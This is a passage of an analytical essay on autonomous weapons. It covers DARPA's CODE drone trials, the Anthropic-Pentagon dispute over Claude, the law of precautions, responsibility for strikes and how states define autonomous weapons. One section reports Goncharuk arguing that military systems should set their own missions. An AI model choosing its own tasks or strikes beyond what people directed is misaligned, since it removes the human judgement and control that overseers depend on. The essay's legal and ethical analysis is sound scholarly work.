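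Deciding what belongs to an air defence is harder still. A radar obviously does, and so does a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile. But the lorry that carries the radar's generator also helps keep the radar running, as does the garage that repairs the lorry. Better recognition software can't settle which of these to include, because even identifying a garage perfectly doesn't establish whether it is a proper target.

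People can combine an aim with other limits. If the weapon checks them all, it can carry out only strikes that its planning software calculates would serve the aim, that hit objects fitting a profile, and that stay within the hard limits. Adding the box, the deadline and the signal type to the corridor order makes it almost the same as the emitter order, though the weapon still has some freedom in the sequence and timing of strikes. Without the profile and the hard limits, the only restraint is the software's estimate of which strikes would serve the aim.

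Some military writers would be satisfied with little more than H. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard gives examples of authority a commander might assign to a machine. The broadest is an order to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area, for a war between major powers in a place with no civilians. The order sets a hard limit on the area but doesn't describe the targets, so the weapon would need a target profile from another source.

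### DARPA's CODE flights

The US military has flown aircraft that pursued a commander's objectives after losing contact. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme to let one person command six or more uncrewed aircraft. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes the original plan, in which the aircraft would recommend actions and a human supervisor would approve them, reject them or ask for more data, so each approval would need a working link.

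DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, which stood in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. After the testers degraded or cut communications, the aircraft kept the "mission plan intent" and carried on without live human direction. They searched for targets, located them and engaged them in simulation, also without satellite navigation. Some targets were in the plan, and others, which DARPA called "pop-up" targets, appeared during the mission.

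In February 2019 the CODE programme held its final demonstration, which flew six Tigershark drones alongside as many as 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reports that the team switched on virtual targets and threats during four runs, with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Earlier drones that lost contact reverted to their last programmed mission, but the CODE aircraft could share information and respond to different targets as they appeared.

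A person still set the objectives and supervised while the link lasted. Once the link was lost, the software allocated the work and responded to the pop-up targets. It is unclear from DARPA's accounts whether the commander had approved particular types of pop-up target beforehand, and therefore how much of the choice was left to the machines. Under the 2012 rule on lost communications, an armed version that behaved like the test aircraft would have needed senior approval as an autonomous weapon.

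The tests are better evidence about planning than about recognition. The targets were virtual, so the aircraft probably never had to distinguish a real launcher from a real lorry in a wood. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The Navy's aviation command was due to take over the software later in 2019.

### Weapons that would set their own missions

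In *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025), Vitaliy Goncharuk argues that Western armed forces should aspire "within five years" to "systems that can determine their own missions". Goncharuk chaired Ukraine's AI committee until 2023 and now runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones. He defines true autonomy as the ability to carry out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data. For the next few years, he expects people to keep setting the goals, for example by sending a munition to hunt air-defence radars in a defined zone. His examples of systems that choose their own missions include an uncrewed submersible that detects an enemy ship and decides to shadow it, and a surveillance drone that detects an opportunity to jam enemy communications and does so.

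Most of Goncharuk's arguments are good reasons to build machines that can finish a task without help, but they don't show that a machine should choose the task. He points out that jamming defeats weapons that need outside signals, and that a new drone pilot needs at least three months of training. He also warns that a remotely controlled evacuation robot may strand a wounded soldier if its link fails.

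A stronger reason is that some opportunities don't last. By the time a submersible has surfaced to report an enemy ship, the ship may be gone. A navy could prepare for some of these cases by instructing the submersible in advance to follow any warship of a given class for up to six hours. Goncharuk's proposal is meant for opportunities that nobody foresaw, which such instructions can't cover.

It's debatable whether Goncharuk's submersible would set its own goals, because it would presumably shadow the ship to serve the navy's wider purposes. In that case, its order is an even more general version of the corridor order. Hard limits would still apply. A submersible confined to one bay, with no torpedoes, could make a bad choice without sinking anything. His two examples involve following and jamming, but his definition of true autonomy also covers missions to destroy targets, where hard limits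 would have to prevent much more harm.

### Language models and the Anthropic dispute

A machine given a general aim has to interpret it, and large language models interpret written instructions well. Their use in weapons became a public dispute in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model, Claude, for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk.

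In its statement on the dispute, Anthropic wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It also offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

The courts have split over the designation. In August a federal judge in California ruled it illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. A restriction trained into a model, like a learned target profile, is hard for its user to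 inspect. Neither ruling settles whether a language model is fit to select targets.

Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models. He also thought the dispute was unnecessary because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to build weapons around such models. He criticised Anthropic for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", since nobody knows what it means.

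One of his reasons for caution is that every weapon has to be tested and evaluated, and it's difficult to work out how to do this for a language model when lives depend on the result. But researchers have begun to build suitable trials. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Papadopoulos et al., 2026), teams of language models defended an area in a simulation that mixed intruders with birds and civilian drones. In some runs, the intruders appeared to the models as drones made from taxidermied birds.

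The largest models run in data centres, which a weapon without communications can't reach. Horowitz therefore thinks that a company offering its model only through the cloud has, for now, a fairly clear way to keep it out of autonomous weapons. This barrier may not last, because small language models can already run on computers like the Jetson Orin found in the V2U, though they are much less capable than the largest ones.

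Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, written for the US National Defense University, that AI systems can't yet interpret intent accurately or weigh consequences morally. They conclude that designating and engaging a target should need immediate human approval. This rule would forbid a weapon without a communications link from engaging any target that a person had not already approved. Models have become better at following complicated instructions since the paper came out, which weakens its point about intent.

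A language model could also be used before the weapon is launched. Corbett's proposal needs software that turns a commander's written order into a list of areas, tasks and target types, and a large model in a data centre could do this. The model might well misread the order, but an officer could check the list against the order and correct it before the drone takes off.

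## Whether instructions set in advance can replace judgement during an attack

An officer who checks a drone's orders before take-off can judge only the situation at that moment, but the drone may strike hours later. People who say that a weapon out of contact "only follows its instructions" usually mean that human judgement still governs the attack, because people wrote the instructions. This is reassuring only if it is safe for people to make no further judgements after launch.

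### The rules on attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of its rules on attack as customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty.

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Even against these targets, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for what counts as excessive, and the answer can change during a war. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attack on a command post would kill five civilians. Destroying the post brings a greater military advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat.

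Article 57 of the Protocol also requires precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians and, where circumstances permit, warn civilians who may be affected. They must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

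A commander can carry out most of these duties before launch, but the duty to cancel an attack depends on facts that emerge later and on someone being able to act on them.

### A launcher beside a clinic

Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds a missile launcher at noon in a disused quarry, 5 kilometres from the nearest village. A commander studies the pictures, expects no civilian harm and sends a loitering munition to destroy the launcher. The munition can recognise this launcher by its radio transmitter, and is allowed to strike it anywhere within 20 kilometres of the quarry until three o'clock. Ten minutes after take-off, jamming permanently cuts the munition's communications link. The launcher's crew keep their transmitter off, drive to the village and park beside a clinic. At two o'clock they switch the transmitter on, and the munition detects the launcher. The explosion would probably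 kill ten patients and staff.

A person chose this launcher and the munition will attack nothing else, so it has no discretion over its target. It is also within every limit it was given. The launcher is still a military objective, so the strike doesn't break the rule of distinction. But suppose any reasonable officer who could see the village would consider ten deaths excessive for one launcher. That officer would have to call off the attack, and no one can reach the munition to do so.

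Whether the commander has broken the law depends partly on what people knew and what they could do about it.

| Situation just before two | Duty to cancel | Other possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| The link works, but nobody is watching the video | Probably broken | Failure to take constant care |
| A scout reports the clinic, but the link is down | Nobody can carry it out | Sending a weapon that might become unreachable, with such wide limits |
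| The link is down and nobody knows about the clinic | Nothing has "become apparent" | The same |

Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, holds that the duty to take precautions applies continuously from activation to the strike. If a cruise missile has a video feed and its operator can abort it, the operator must watch the feed and abort if the balance of civilian harm and military advantage changes significantly. In Ford's view, it would not be enough to take care at launch and then ignore a weapon that loiters for months. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* likewise says that armed forces can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground.

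But when Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack covers only those with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, the commander whose link has failed doesn't break the duty, even after receiving the scout's report.

Nobody has a duty to cancel an attack that nobody can stop, which seems to reward an army for buying weapons without communication links. The duty to choose suitable weapons partly removes this incentive. Schmitt and Thurnher say that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would do the job with less harm to civilians, without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. But if the enemy is jamming every radio in the area, there may be no controllable weapon to choose instead.

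### Deciding at noon for two o'clock

Schmitt and Thurnher's main argument is that people make the legal judgements before the attack, some when they program the weapon and the most important one when a commander orders it into a particular place. A commander who expects jamming should recognise that launch will probably be the last chance to judge. The commander therefore has to decide whether a strike would be lawful at every time and place the orders allow, which is much harder than deciding whether it would be lawful now. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since a human last set its parameters.

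By this standard, the commander probably made a mistake at noon, because launchers move and there was a village within the permitted area. A tighter limit on time or place would have prevented the strike on the clinic. Suppose the launcher's crew need 5 minutes to pack up and then drive at 40 kilometres an hour, so they can't reach the village in less than 12.5 minutes. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour from 20 kilometres away reaches the quarry in 12 minutes, so the commander could have set it to abort the attack after 12.5. Alternatively, the commander could have allowed it to strike only within a kilometre of the quarry. It would then not have struck the launcher beside the clinic, even though it had no information about clinics.

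Fire-and-forget weapons are a precedent for this view. Pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see, and Schmitt and Thurnher note that nobody seriously argues that those weapons are unlawful in themselves. They also cite an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, a flight of about four hours at 500 miles an hour. If the law required someone to be able to stop every attack until the last moment, many missiles and every artillery shell would be illegal.

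The precedent shows that the law allows a gap between the last human judgement and the explosion, but not how long the gap may be or how much may change during it. An air-to-air missile flies for a minute or two at most, and planners can study a cruise missile's target building for weeks. Neither is much like a three-hour search for a vehicle that can drive into a village.

Limits on place also fail if civilians move into the permitted area. Suppose the launcher stays in the quarry, but each hour there is a 5% chance that displaced families will arrive and camp beside it. The chance is about 0.9% over ten minutes and about 14% over three hours. If a strike on the camp would kill ten people, the expected number of deaths rises from less than 0.1 to about 1.4. Only the time limit reduces this risk, and any limit long enough to be useful still leaves some of it.

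*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports critics' objection that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to meet the demands of precaution in general use. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept this and still defend particular uses, such as an attack on tanks in a remote desert. They draw a comparison with Iraq's Scud missiles, which were too inaccurate for lawful use against targets in cities but accurate enough for lawful use against troops in open desert. Their defence therefore covers many fewer attacks than the assurance that a weapon "only follows its instructions".

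### Changes that the weapon cannot detect

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people could give a weapon a limit on acceptable civilian harm for each type of target, so that it could reassess an attack itself. They think a limit of one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and a commander who considered that too high at some stage of the war would not use the weapon. Ford sees no legal objection to a weapon that takes its own precautions, provided the commander is reasonably certain it will take them properly.

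This could have saved the clinic if the munition had carried an up-to-date map of medical buildings. Counting the people at risk would be harder, because a camera can't see patients through a roof, and trained software may fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

The military advantage, the other side of the comparison, is even harder to assess. If the two armies agree a ceasefire at one o'clock, the launcher may have very little military value by two, but it looks the same from the air. A target's value can also rise. In Ford's example, one unarmed bridging vehicle matters little on a large battlefield until hundreds of enemy vehicles need it to cross a river.

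Ford also describes three enemy tank battalions with 58 tanks each, and a separate autonomous weapon attacking each battalion. As tanks in one battalion are destroyed, those remaining in the others become more valuable, so each weapon needs information about the rest of the battle. He lists four ways to deal with this: weapons that share information or detect losses themselves, short or limited missions, updates from operators, and continued human control. A weapon with no communications can't receive updates or be controlled, and it can detect only the losses within view of its own sensors. Its users therefore have to rely mainly on keeping the mission short and limited.

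The Swiss law professor Marco Sassóli, whom Ford quotes, considers this the most serious legal argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. Ford replies that the value of some targets changes slowly. An enemy headquarters will probably be worth about as much in the evening as it was in the morning, so a commander can judge its value in advance much more safely than a launcher's.

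### The case against binding discretion in advance

The legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, found the usual debate unsatisfying. One side argued that autonomous weapons would be acceptable if they produced good results, and the other that they would be wrong even then. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented their alternative to diplomats in Geneva. It borrows from administrative law, the law on how officials use their powers, and runs roughly as follows:

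1. A state that uses force in modern war is exercising executive power over individuals, including civilians on the other side.
2. Officials who exercise such power must consider each case on its merits, and may not bind their discretion in advance.
3. In an attack, this duty lasts until the final moment before someone pulls the trigger.
4. An autonomous weapon can't exercise real discretion, so using one binds the decision in advance.
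5. States therefore may not let such weapons make the final decision to target or kill.

Lieblich uses "discretion" to mean the considered judgement that officials owe to the people they affect. A radar hunter lacks this, though it has discretion over targets in the sense used so far. He objects that the weapon selects its target without that judgement.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty to exercise discretion. Considering a person's individual case shows that person respect, and in a complicated world, officials who can't adjust their decisions will make bad ones in the long run. He responds directly to Schmitt and Thurnher's argument that people exercise discretion earlier, when they program and launch the weapon. He thinks it is wrong to exercise it only then.

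He also argues that if commanders can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, it must be too simple to satisfy the law's complex standards, and if they can't, they aren't really exercising discretion through it. If they can adjust it until the last minute, he adds, it may not be autonomous.

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, fears that people will become at best "programmers of the law", which he calls a poor substitute for human reasoning.

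### Does the law require judgement until the last moment?

The premise about executive power is the most controversial. Lieblich concedes that justice and due process were traditionally foreign to war, which people saw as a struggle between whole nations. He thinks this has changed because most wars now involve advanced armies fighting armed groups in weak or failing states, where an attacker may be the only authority able to protect civilians. This is a reasonable description of a long drone campaign over a country with no air defences. It fits the war between Russia and Ukraine less well, so the argument is weakest for that kind of war, where heavy jamming makes weapons lose their links much more often.

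The duty not to bind one's discretion is less strict than Lieblich's summary suggests. He cites a British case from 1971, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*. The ministry could give grants for new equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that officials may follow a rule made in advance as long as they remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

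The case supports both sides. Schmitt and Thurnher can argue that general rules set in advance are a normal part of good administration. Lieblich can argue that the clinic is a new fact, and that nobody can raise it if the munition has no link. That objection is more about losing the link than about letting the weapon choose its target, so it also applies to the munition hunting one chosen launcher, and arguably to a cruise missile.

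That is a problem for Lieblich's premise about the final moment. For a cruise missile, the last human decision comes at launch, perhaps hours before impact. If Lieblich treats the launch as pulling the trigger, the missile is lawful, but so is the munition sent after one launcher. If he means the moment of impact, he has to condemn weapons that nearly everyone accepts. He could reply that a person must have considered the particular target before committing the weapon. His argument would then apply to a radar hunter but not to the cruise missile or the munition sent after one launcher. That distinction is sensible, but it leaves the people in the clinic unprotected.

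The claim that machines can't exercise discretion is explicitly about existing machines. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that future weapons might do it as well as people or better. AI has improved greatly since Lieblich spoke. But even a munition that could weigh the clinic against the launcher would need to know about the ceasefire, and better AI wouldn't give it that information if it had no communications.

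Jensen also uses a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot in bad weather attacks a target that other people have chosen and checked. The pilot can't see the target and has to trust the briefing and the aircraft's systems. The scenario is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target. It is weaker evidence that judgement can end before the attack does, because headquarters can still radio the pilot to turn back.

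Schmitt and Thurnher consider places without civilians the easiest case. Lieblich answers that some discretion is needed even there, because the law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. This objection matters a great deal for a weapon that attacks people, but much less for one that attacks missiles or uncrewed boats.

Schmitt and Thurnher's view is the stronger account of existing law. The treaty text does not forbid an attack merely because nobody can stop it, and states have long used weapons that cannot be stopped after launch. Lieblich and Benvenisti make a better case for what the law should become, particularly for weapons that search for hours among civilians. But even under Schmitt and Thurnher's view, the limits set on the weapon must be tight enough that the judgement made at launch will probably still be right when it strikes.

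### When the law permits an attack but does not require it

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't oblige anyone to carry them out, so it matters that people can do more than the law requires.

Suppose the launcher beside the clinic is about to fire at a city, and a lawyer concludes that ten deaths from striking it would not be excessive. An officer watching the video might still wait five minutes because the crew have started the engine and seem about to leave. People could program the munition to wait too, and it might hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. But they would have to think of the situation beforehand, whereas the officer can judge it as it happens.

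### Robillard and Sparrow

The assurance that a weapon only follows instructions is, in ethics, a claim about who decided to attack. The philosopher Michael Robillard defends a version of this claim in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), arguing that the decisions people attribute to an autonomous weapon really belong to those who designed and deployed it. In his view, the weapon is something like an institution in physical form, a set of human decisions built into a machine.

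Robillard also argues that critics are inconsistent when they describe a machine that makes genuine moral decisions but can't be responsible for them. If it makes genuine decisions, he says, it is an agent and bears responsibility itself. If it doesn't, people made the decisions, and dividing responsibility among them is the same problem as in any other collective undertaking.

One of his targets is Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow starts from the principle that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The AI has its own reasons for the attack and is not malfunctioning. Sparrow asks who is to blame.

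Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible for an attack. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns and chooses for itself, the less they can predict or control it. The commanding officer gave it a mission, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, those orders don't determine whom it kills. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless we can punish it, and he doubts that a machine can suffer in the way punishment requires. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who acts independently enough that adults don't fully control what happens, but isn't mature enough to take full responsibility.

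Robillard and Sparrow disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly have different machines in mind.

| Weapon | What people can foresee | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile sent to a building | The target | Robillard's |
| Radar hunter | The kind of target, but not which one | Robillard's |
| Drone with a trained classifier | Roughly how often it errs in tests, but not which objects it will mistake | Robillard's, with some strain |
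| Aircraft that learns in service and has orders to keep a corridor clear | Little beyond the aim | Sparrow's |

Sparrow's worry about a gap in responsibility barely applies to a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Its commander knows that it will dive on any signal that matches its programmed targets, and can be blamed for sending it to a place where such signals come from beside a clinic. The gap appears when people can't connect the outcome to anything they chose, and the lack of a communications link doesn't create that problem. Most of today's weapons with fixed software are some way from that point.

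Robillard's argument also has a gap, because even if humans made every decision that led to a strike, it doesn't follow that anyone decided on that strike. One engineer chose the training pictures, another approved the test results, an officer drew the search area, and an operator launched the weapon. Each may have acted sensibly on what they knew. The British government blamed no single cause for the Patriot attack on the Tornado, even though a human crew had fired the missile.

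Sparrow's starting point may also be too demanding. Artillery shells sometimes fall short because of a hidden defect and kill people nobody meant to kill. If wars were unjust whenever nobody could be blamed for such a death, few wars with modern weapons could be just. Sparrow could answer that the shell malfunctioned, whereas the aircraft in his example worked as designed. The difference is real, but a radar hunter that dives on a transmitter beside a clinic is also working as designed, and its commander can still be held responsible.

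### Who answers for a strike that nobody wanted

Suppose a munition stays within its area and time limit but misidentifies a tractor as a launcher and kills a farmer. Nobody disobeyed an order or wanted this to happen.

When a weapon following preset instructions kills civilians, often no one will have committed a crime. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an operator who knows a weapon can't distinguish civilians from combatants, and sends it where the two are mixed, commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Commanders who ordered the attack, or knew about it and did nothing, are also guilty. Designers are guilty only if they built the weapon to commit such crimes. But if the officer had good test results and chose reasonable limits for the weapon, there may be no crime. Proportionality depends on what the attacker reasonably expected. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker who reasonably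 expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the rule, provided that five would not have been excessive.

Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that the usual ways of holding people accountable depend on control or foresight, and that greater autonomy reduces both. Jensen replies that the treaty, read properly, leaves no gap in accountability. Its precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and he takes that phrase to include senior commanders and the people who develop, review and approve weapons. During the negotiations, several governments complained that the phrase might put too heavy a burden on junior officers.

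His reading makes it easier to find someone who had a duty, but that person may not have broken it. For cases without criminal intent, Jensen cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative accountability: inquiries, disciplinary measures and changes to procedure. An inquiry into the farmer's death could establish who set the search area, what error rate they had accepted and whether they had ignored a warning. It could also recommend a smaller area next time, even if nobody deserved punishment.

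The state can also be responsible. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its obligations, even if no one is convicted. But there still has to be a breach, so if every precaution was reasonable, the farmer's family may have no legal claim to compensation under the law of war.

Governments could change that by agreeing to pay regardless of fault, as they have for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would compensate victims' families and give armies a financial reason to set tighter limits. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be fairly blamed for a death, and armies would probably object that it penalises lawful attacks.

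In the earlier calculation with invented figures, an army that sent out a hundred searching munitions on a hunch could expect about 14 wrong strikes. Whoever approved the launches with those figures available accepted that about 14 such strikes would happen, even though nobody chose the victims and each strike looks like an accident on its own. That person should have to defend the whole decision, including the search area, the flight time and the error rate.

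A mistake also becomes harder to excuse as unforeseen each time it happens. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which judged claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war, faulted Eritrea for not acting to prevent a recurrence after an air attack missed its planned targets. If an army learns that its munitions misidentify a certain kind of tractor as a launcher and sends them over farmland again with the same software and limits, it is much harder to call the next death an accident.

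## How states define an autonomous weapon

The same law of war applies to a munition that picks its own target as to a rifle. Governments that want special rules for autonomous weapons first have to agree which weapons those are. States have argued about this in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Most of their definitions require either that nobody can reach or stop the weapon, that it understands what its commanders want, or that it chooses its own target.

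In a 2016 working paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin sorted the older definitions differently, by the weapon's relation to its operator, its abilities, and the legal importance of its tasks. His scheme separates the American definition from the Red Cross one, although both are based on selecting and attacking targets. Some governments combined several tests. The Holy See, for instance, considered how closely and how long people supervise the weapon, how predictable it is, and where it operates.

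### France and the missing link

France told the talks in 2016 that a lethal autonomous weapon has "absolutely no link (of communication or control) with the chain of command", as *Autonomous weapon diplomacy* reports. Under France's definition, the weapon also had to move, adapt to its surroundings, select a target and open fire without anyone's approval. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021), France excluded remotely operated and supervised weapons because a human operator remains involved.

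French objections to such weapons are largely about command. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, written for the French armed forces, lists reasons for renouncing them. The weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must have its forces freely at its disposal, offer no assurance of compliance with the law of war, and violate French military ethics.

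The lack of a communications link is a poor test by itself, because it covers too many familiar things. An artillery shell has no link, and neither does a reconnaissance drone flying home with a broken radio, which isn't going to attack anyone. A weapon's classification can also change in mid-flight. A drone sent against a chosen gun would become autonomous when a jammer was switched on and stop being autonomous when the jammer was switched off, so a lawyer who reviewed the drone before purchase could not classify it. A manufacturer could also easily escape the definition by adding a receiver to a weapon like the Harpy, which would still pick which radar to dive on.

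France's other conditions exclude the shell and the cruise missile, since neither selects a target. They come close to including the Harpy. This is awkward because the Harpy had already been in service for years when War on the Rocks noted that weapons autonomous in the French sense did not yet exist.

Later French papers put less weight on the link. France (2021) described "fully" autonomous weapons as acting without supervision or dependence on a command chain, either "by setting their own objectives" or by changing their own program or mission without human approval. The ethics committee likewise defined them as able to change their own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets. France (2024) proposed one tier for "fully" autonomous weapons and another for "partially" autonomous weapons, which receive their tasks from military command.

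Under this revised test the Harpy is only partially autonomous, because it cannot rewrite the list of radar signals that people gave it. Hardly any weapon could count as fully autonomous, because a weapon with frozen software can't change its own rules, though one that keeps learning in service might. A ban on the first tier would affect very few weapons, so the protection that the French approach offers depends almost entirely on the rules for the second tier.

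### China and the weapon that nobody can stop

In an April 2018 position paper, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. It is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started ("impossibility for termination"), it kills indiscriminately, and it learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. In 2022 China kept these features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added an "acceptable" class of weapons that may be highly autonomous but stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

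The third feature alone covers a bullet, a 1980s Tomahawk and a Harpy, but almost no weapon has all five. The Harpy doesn't learn, so it isn't "unacceptable", but its crew can't suspend it, so it isn't "acceptable" either. A ban limited to weapons that kill indiscriminately would also add little, since the law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

In September 2026, the talks considered excluding a weapon from the definition only if people had determined both its target and the moment of attack. China's delegates urged caution because this definition could cover many weapons that China regards as non-autonomous. They pointed out that weapons "activated passively" have existed since the First World War. Whoever lays a mine, for example, can't know when it will explode.

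### Britain and the grasp of aims

Britain's 2011 definition, which Boulanin quotes, required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. British doctrine contrasted this with an automated system, which follows predefined rules and is therefore predictable to anyone who knows them. An autonomous aircraft would be predictable overall, though its individual actions might not be.

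The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons let Britain keep its existing weapons out of the talks. *Keeping Control* quotes Britain's view that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist", and that highly automated weapons already in service should not be part of the discussion. Britain relies on automatic guns to protect its ships, so its interest in excluding them is understandable, and the distinction also makes some engineering sense.

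But the British definition excludes nearly every weapon that worries people. A Harpy that attacks radars, a munition with a trained classifier that attacks whatever resembles a launcher, and a mine all lack any understanding of why they are used, yet each can kill somebody whom no person chose. A machine that understood its commander's intent might hold fire when the target drove up to a clinic, so the definition would restrict the more careful weapon and leave the cruder ones unrestricted. It is also hard to apply. Language models now follow written aims quite well, and inspectors would have to decide whether that counts as understanding before they could say whether a weapon fell under the rules.

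Britain has since dropped this approach without adopting another definition of its own. In 2022 it said it opposed AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". A House of Lords committee recommended adopting an operational definition in December 2023, but the government declined. In September 2026, however, Britain joined a consensus on a UN description that doesn't mention understanding. A transcript of the next meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Britain's delegate calling the result a significant milestone.

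### The Red Cross and the Dutch advisers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon by what it does. Its 2015 wording covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the weapon's operator may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when and where. This concerns the ICRC because the law requires people to limit an attack's effects, which is difficult if they can't predict what they are attacking.

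Two Dutch advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, proposed a narrower definition in 2015, and the Dutch government adopted it. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. The advisers included the decision to deploy because they thought people could exercise meaningful control in what they called the "wider loop", by choosing the weapon, the criteria and the circumstances beforehand.

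This definition is unusually clear that predefined criteria are compatible with autonomy. Its weakness is the last condition, which excludes an air-defence system in automatic mode as long as an operator can intervene, even if the operator has only two seconds for each missile.

The table applies each test to a cruise missile with no data link, a standard Harpy, and an imaginary Harpy whose crew could call off an attack.

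| Test | Cruise missile | Harpy | Harpy with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link with the chain of command, taken alone | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Nobody can stop it, taken alone | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| French "fully" autonomous weapon, 2021 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's five features together | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Older British definition | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
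| Dutch advisory definition | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Red Cross definition | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Of the tests in the table, only the Red Cross test covers both Harpies and excludes the cruise missile. The US definition of an autonomous weapon does the same, since it includes weapons that a person supervises.

### The UN expert group's description

A Group of Governmental Experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked from 2024 to 2026 on a text that all the convention's parties could accept. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) doubted that the parties would agree on one, because they disagreed about both the definition and human control. They adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

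The description changed between drafts. A July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), referred to a weapon that can "select and engage a target" after activation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, used "identify, select, and engage". The extra verb probably narrows the description, since a simple mine explodes under pressure without identifying anything. The June 2026 draft kept all three functions. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target as the core of the definition.

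The December draft also addresses the claim that a weapon only follows its instructions, stating that a weapon isn't excluded from the definition merely because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". A Harpy still counts as an autonomous weapon even though its users set its parameters when they load the radar signals.

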